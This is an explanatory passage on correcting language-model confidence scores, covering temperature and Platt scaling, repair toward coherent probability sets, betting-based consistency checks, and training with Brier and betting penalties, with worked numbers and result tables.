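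GPT-5.2's answers scored 0.95 were right 85% of the time. To correct this, temperature scaling must reduce their log-odds from 2.94 to 1.73, so T is 1.70. The same T turns 0.99 into 0.94 and 0.80 into 0.69, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. If answers scored 0.50 were right only 30% of the time, no value of T would correct that score. Platt scaling could match both rates, with a = 0.88 and b = −0.85.

A score of exactly 1 still needs a cap, because its log-odds are infinite and stay infinite after scaling. The alternative is to replace the curve with a table of success rates, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.00 becomes 0.79.

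Recalibration also can't improve the ranking, because an increasing curve keeps the answers in the same order and can't separate answers that had the same score.

The method needs labelled outcomes, and it needs more of them where errors are rarer. Suppose answers scored 0.99 are wrong 1% of the time. A sample of 200 such answers has about a one-in-seven chance of containing no errors, in which case a table of success rates would show 1.00. The difference would barely change an average, but a rule that multiplies odds would treat those answers as certain.

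A correction curve may not apply outside the conditions it was fitted to. Kim and Kang's isotonic curves failed when applied to another prompt, and a change of subject can do similar harm without any warning. If a model is calibrated on a mixture of subjects but not on each one, a curve fitted to the mixture leaves its scores unchanged, so they stay miscalibrated within individual subjects. A hospital needs a separate curve fitted to labelled medical answers.

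Recalibration can even make coherent scores incoherent. Suppose the scores for the three possible results of a medical test are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1. Temperature scaling with T = 1.70, applied to each score separately, turns them into 0.50, 0.38 and 0.31, which sum to almost 1.2. A designer can avoid this by rescaling the set together, but only if she knows which claims belong to it.

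### Moving scores to the nearest coherent set

Incoherence can be fixed with a separate repair that needs no data on outcomes. The designer replaces the scores with the closest set that obeys the probability axioms, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. For the earlier scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the repair subtracts 0.15 from each, giving 0.55 and 0.45.

| | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
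|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| The claim is false | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The error falls by 0.045 whichever of the two claims is true. The two scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The two possible truths are then the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. The repair moves the original point perpendicularly onto that line. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to either truth falls by the square of the distance moved, here 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier result to show that, for larger sets of claims, the error falls by at least the square of the distance moved. This also holds when the designer enforces only some of the axioms, as she usually must for large sets.

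The guarantee covers the total, not each score. If the claim is true, its own score gets worse, falling from 0.7 to 0.55, and the gain comes entirely from the negation. In that case, a system that uses only the claim's score would have done better without the repair. The guarantee also does not cover yes/no decisions. Dragonevskiy applied a repair of this kind to an untrained small model's scores for 206 pairs of claims. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that stated one claim in two ways.

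*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, measures incoherence with a different kind of bet, and the measurement yields a repair as well. It treats the forecasts as prices in an automated market with logarithmic payoffs. A trader who moves the price of a claim from a to p gains ln(p/a) if the claim is true and ln((1−p)/(1−a)) if it is false. For a claim priced at a and its negation at b, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is

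−2 ln(√(a(1−b)) + √((1−a)b)).

For scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the trader makes a profit of 0.095 by moving the price of the claim to 0.555 and the price of its negation to 0.445. These prices are almost the same as the 0.55 and 0.45 above. Replacing the original scores with them is guaranteed to improve the logarithmic score, a standard alternative to the Brier score, by the same 0.095.

Logarithmic payoffs make the test stricter near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 for a claim and its negation sum to 1.01, as do scores of 0.02 and 0.99, but the second pair gives the trader about 17 times as much profit. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which corresponds to a sum of about 1.1 near the middle of the scale. According to *Revealed Rationality*, they found substantial violations even in models with extended reasoning, and more consistent forecasters also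 tended to be more accurate.

Repair is harder to organise when several models or components each supply part of the answer. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that each component can be consistent on its own while the components contradict one another. Calibrating them one at a time can't reveal this because the constraint applies across components, so the repair has to use all their scores together. Asking about related events in one prompt worked well for GPT-OSS-120B, but Kotawala reports that three ways of leaving the problem to the language models each failed or made things worse: retrieving more information, telling the models about the partition, and adding another model to combine the answers.

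A repaired score can still be badly wrong, because making a model's scores consistent with each other doesn't make them accurate. If a model gives 0.95 to the myth that people use only 10% of their brains and 0.15 to its negation, the repair changes the scores to 0.90 and 0.10, which sum to 1 but still strongly favor the myth.

### Training for calibrated scores

Developers can also try to train the model to give better scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess earns no less than declining to answer, so this reward doesn't encourage the model to express doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) presents a method called RLCR, in which the model also states a confidence q and the reward is reduced by the squared difference between q and the outcome. A right answer then earns 1 − (1−q)²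 and a wrong one −q².

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for an answer is highest when it reports its confidence honestly (q = p). That maximum is p², so answers that are more likely to be right still have a higher expected reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty would also reward honest confidence, but could give a higher expected reward for a deliberately wrong answer. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the expected reward under that penalty would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that the model knows is wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would receive 0.

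RLCR substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers trained to score finished answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Whether calibration brings coherence

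A reward for calibration is computed from one answer at a time, so it doesn't compare the scores for related claims. For example, if 70% of a set of claims are true, a model might give them all 0.7 when asked in one format. In another format, it might give 0.9 to half of them, of which 90% are true, and 0.5 to the rest, of which 50% are true. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both formats, yet each claim gets two different scores, and a trader could profit on every claim by buying a bet at the lower score and selling it at the higher one.

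Dragonevskiy's training experiments support this, though mainly on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. All the trained versions learned from questions with known answers. One version added a Brier penalty for miscalibrated scores. Another added both the Brier penalty and a betting penalty, equal to the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats.

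| Training | Typical miss from 1 for a claim and its negation | Average difference between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Correct answers only | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| With Brier penalty | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| With Brier and betting penalties | 0.003 | 0.08 |

The Brier penalty more than halved the negation error, probably because the training data included negated claims with their correct answers. It did not reduce the difference between formats, which shrank only when the training penalised it directly.

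The betting penalty depends on the Brier penalty as much as the reverse. Without the Brier penalty, two of four runs gained coherence but lost accuracy, either by giving 0.5 to everything or by giving extreme scores that were consistent with one another but not with the facts. With both penalties, eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training on correct answers alone. The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy in one of four runs fell to 51.3%, about what guessing would give.

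*Revealed Rationality* reports, however, that Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts, without rewarding consistency, and that it then committed fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks. Training for accuracy can therefore make a model somewhat more coherent, perhaps when the training questions are varied enough, but it is not guaranteed to. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for a whole set of related answers. Their measure of guaranteed profit could serve as the reward because a computer can calculate it exactly.

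### Which premise each correction restores

The corrections address different premises of the argument for putting scores into a formal method, so success with one says little about the others.

| Correction | Premise it helps to restore | Premise it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The scale supports the arithmetic | Scores for related claims fit together |
| Nearest coherent set | Scores for related claims fit together | The scale supports the arithmetic |
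| Fitted pooling, or a fitted discount for dependent sources | The designer knows how the sources are related, but only on average | The score doesn't change with irrelevant wording |
| Training with a Brier penalty | The scale supports the arithmetic, on questions like those in training | The score doesn't change with irrelevant wording |
| Training with a betting penalty as well | Related claims and different formats agree, for the patterns in training | The designer knows how the sources are related |

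A designer can combine recalibration with coherence repair, but recalibrating after the repair can undo it. The designer should therefore recalibrate first, then repair coherence, and then check calibration again.

Correction only works if each score refers to a definite claim and a definite quantity, and no correction can ensure that. For example, if some scores are for the answer "false" and others are for the claim itself, a correction curve fitted to all of them together will be wrong for both kinds.
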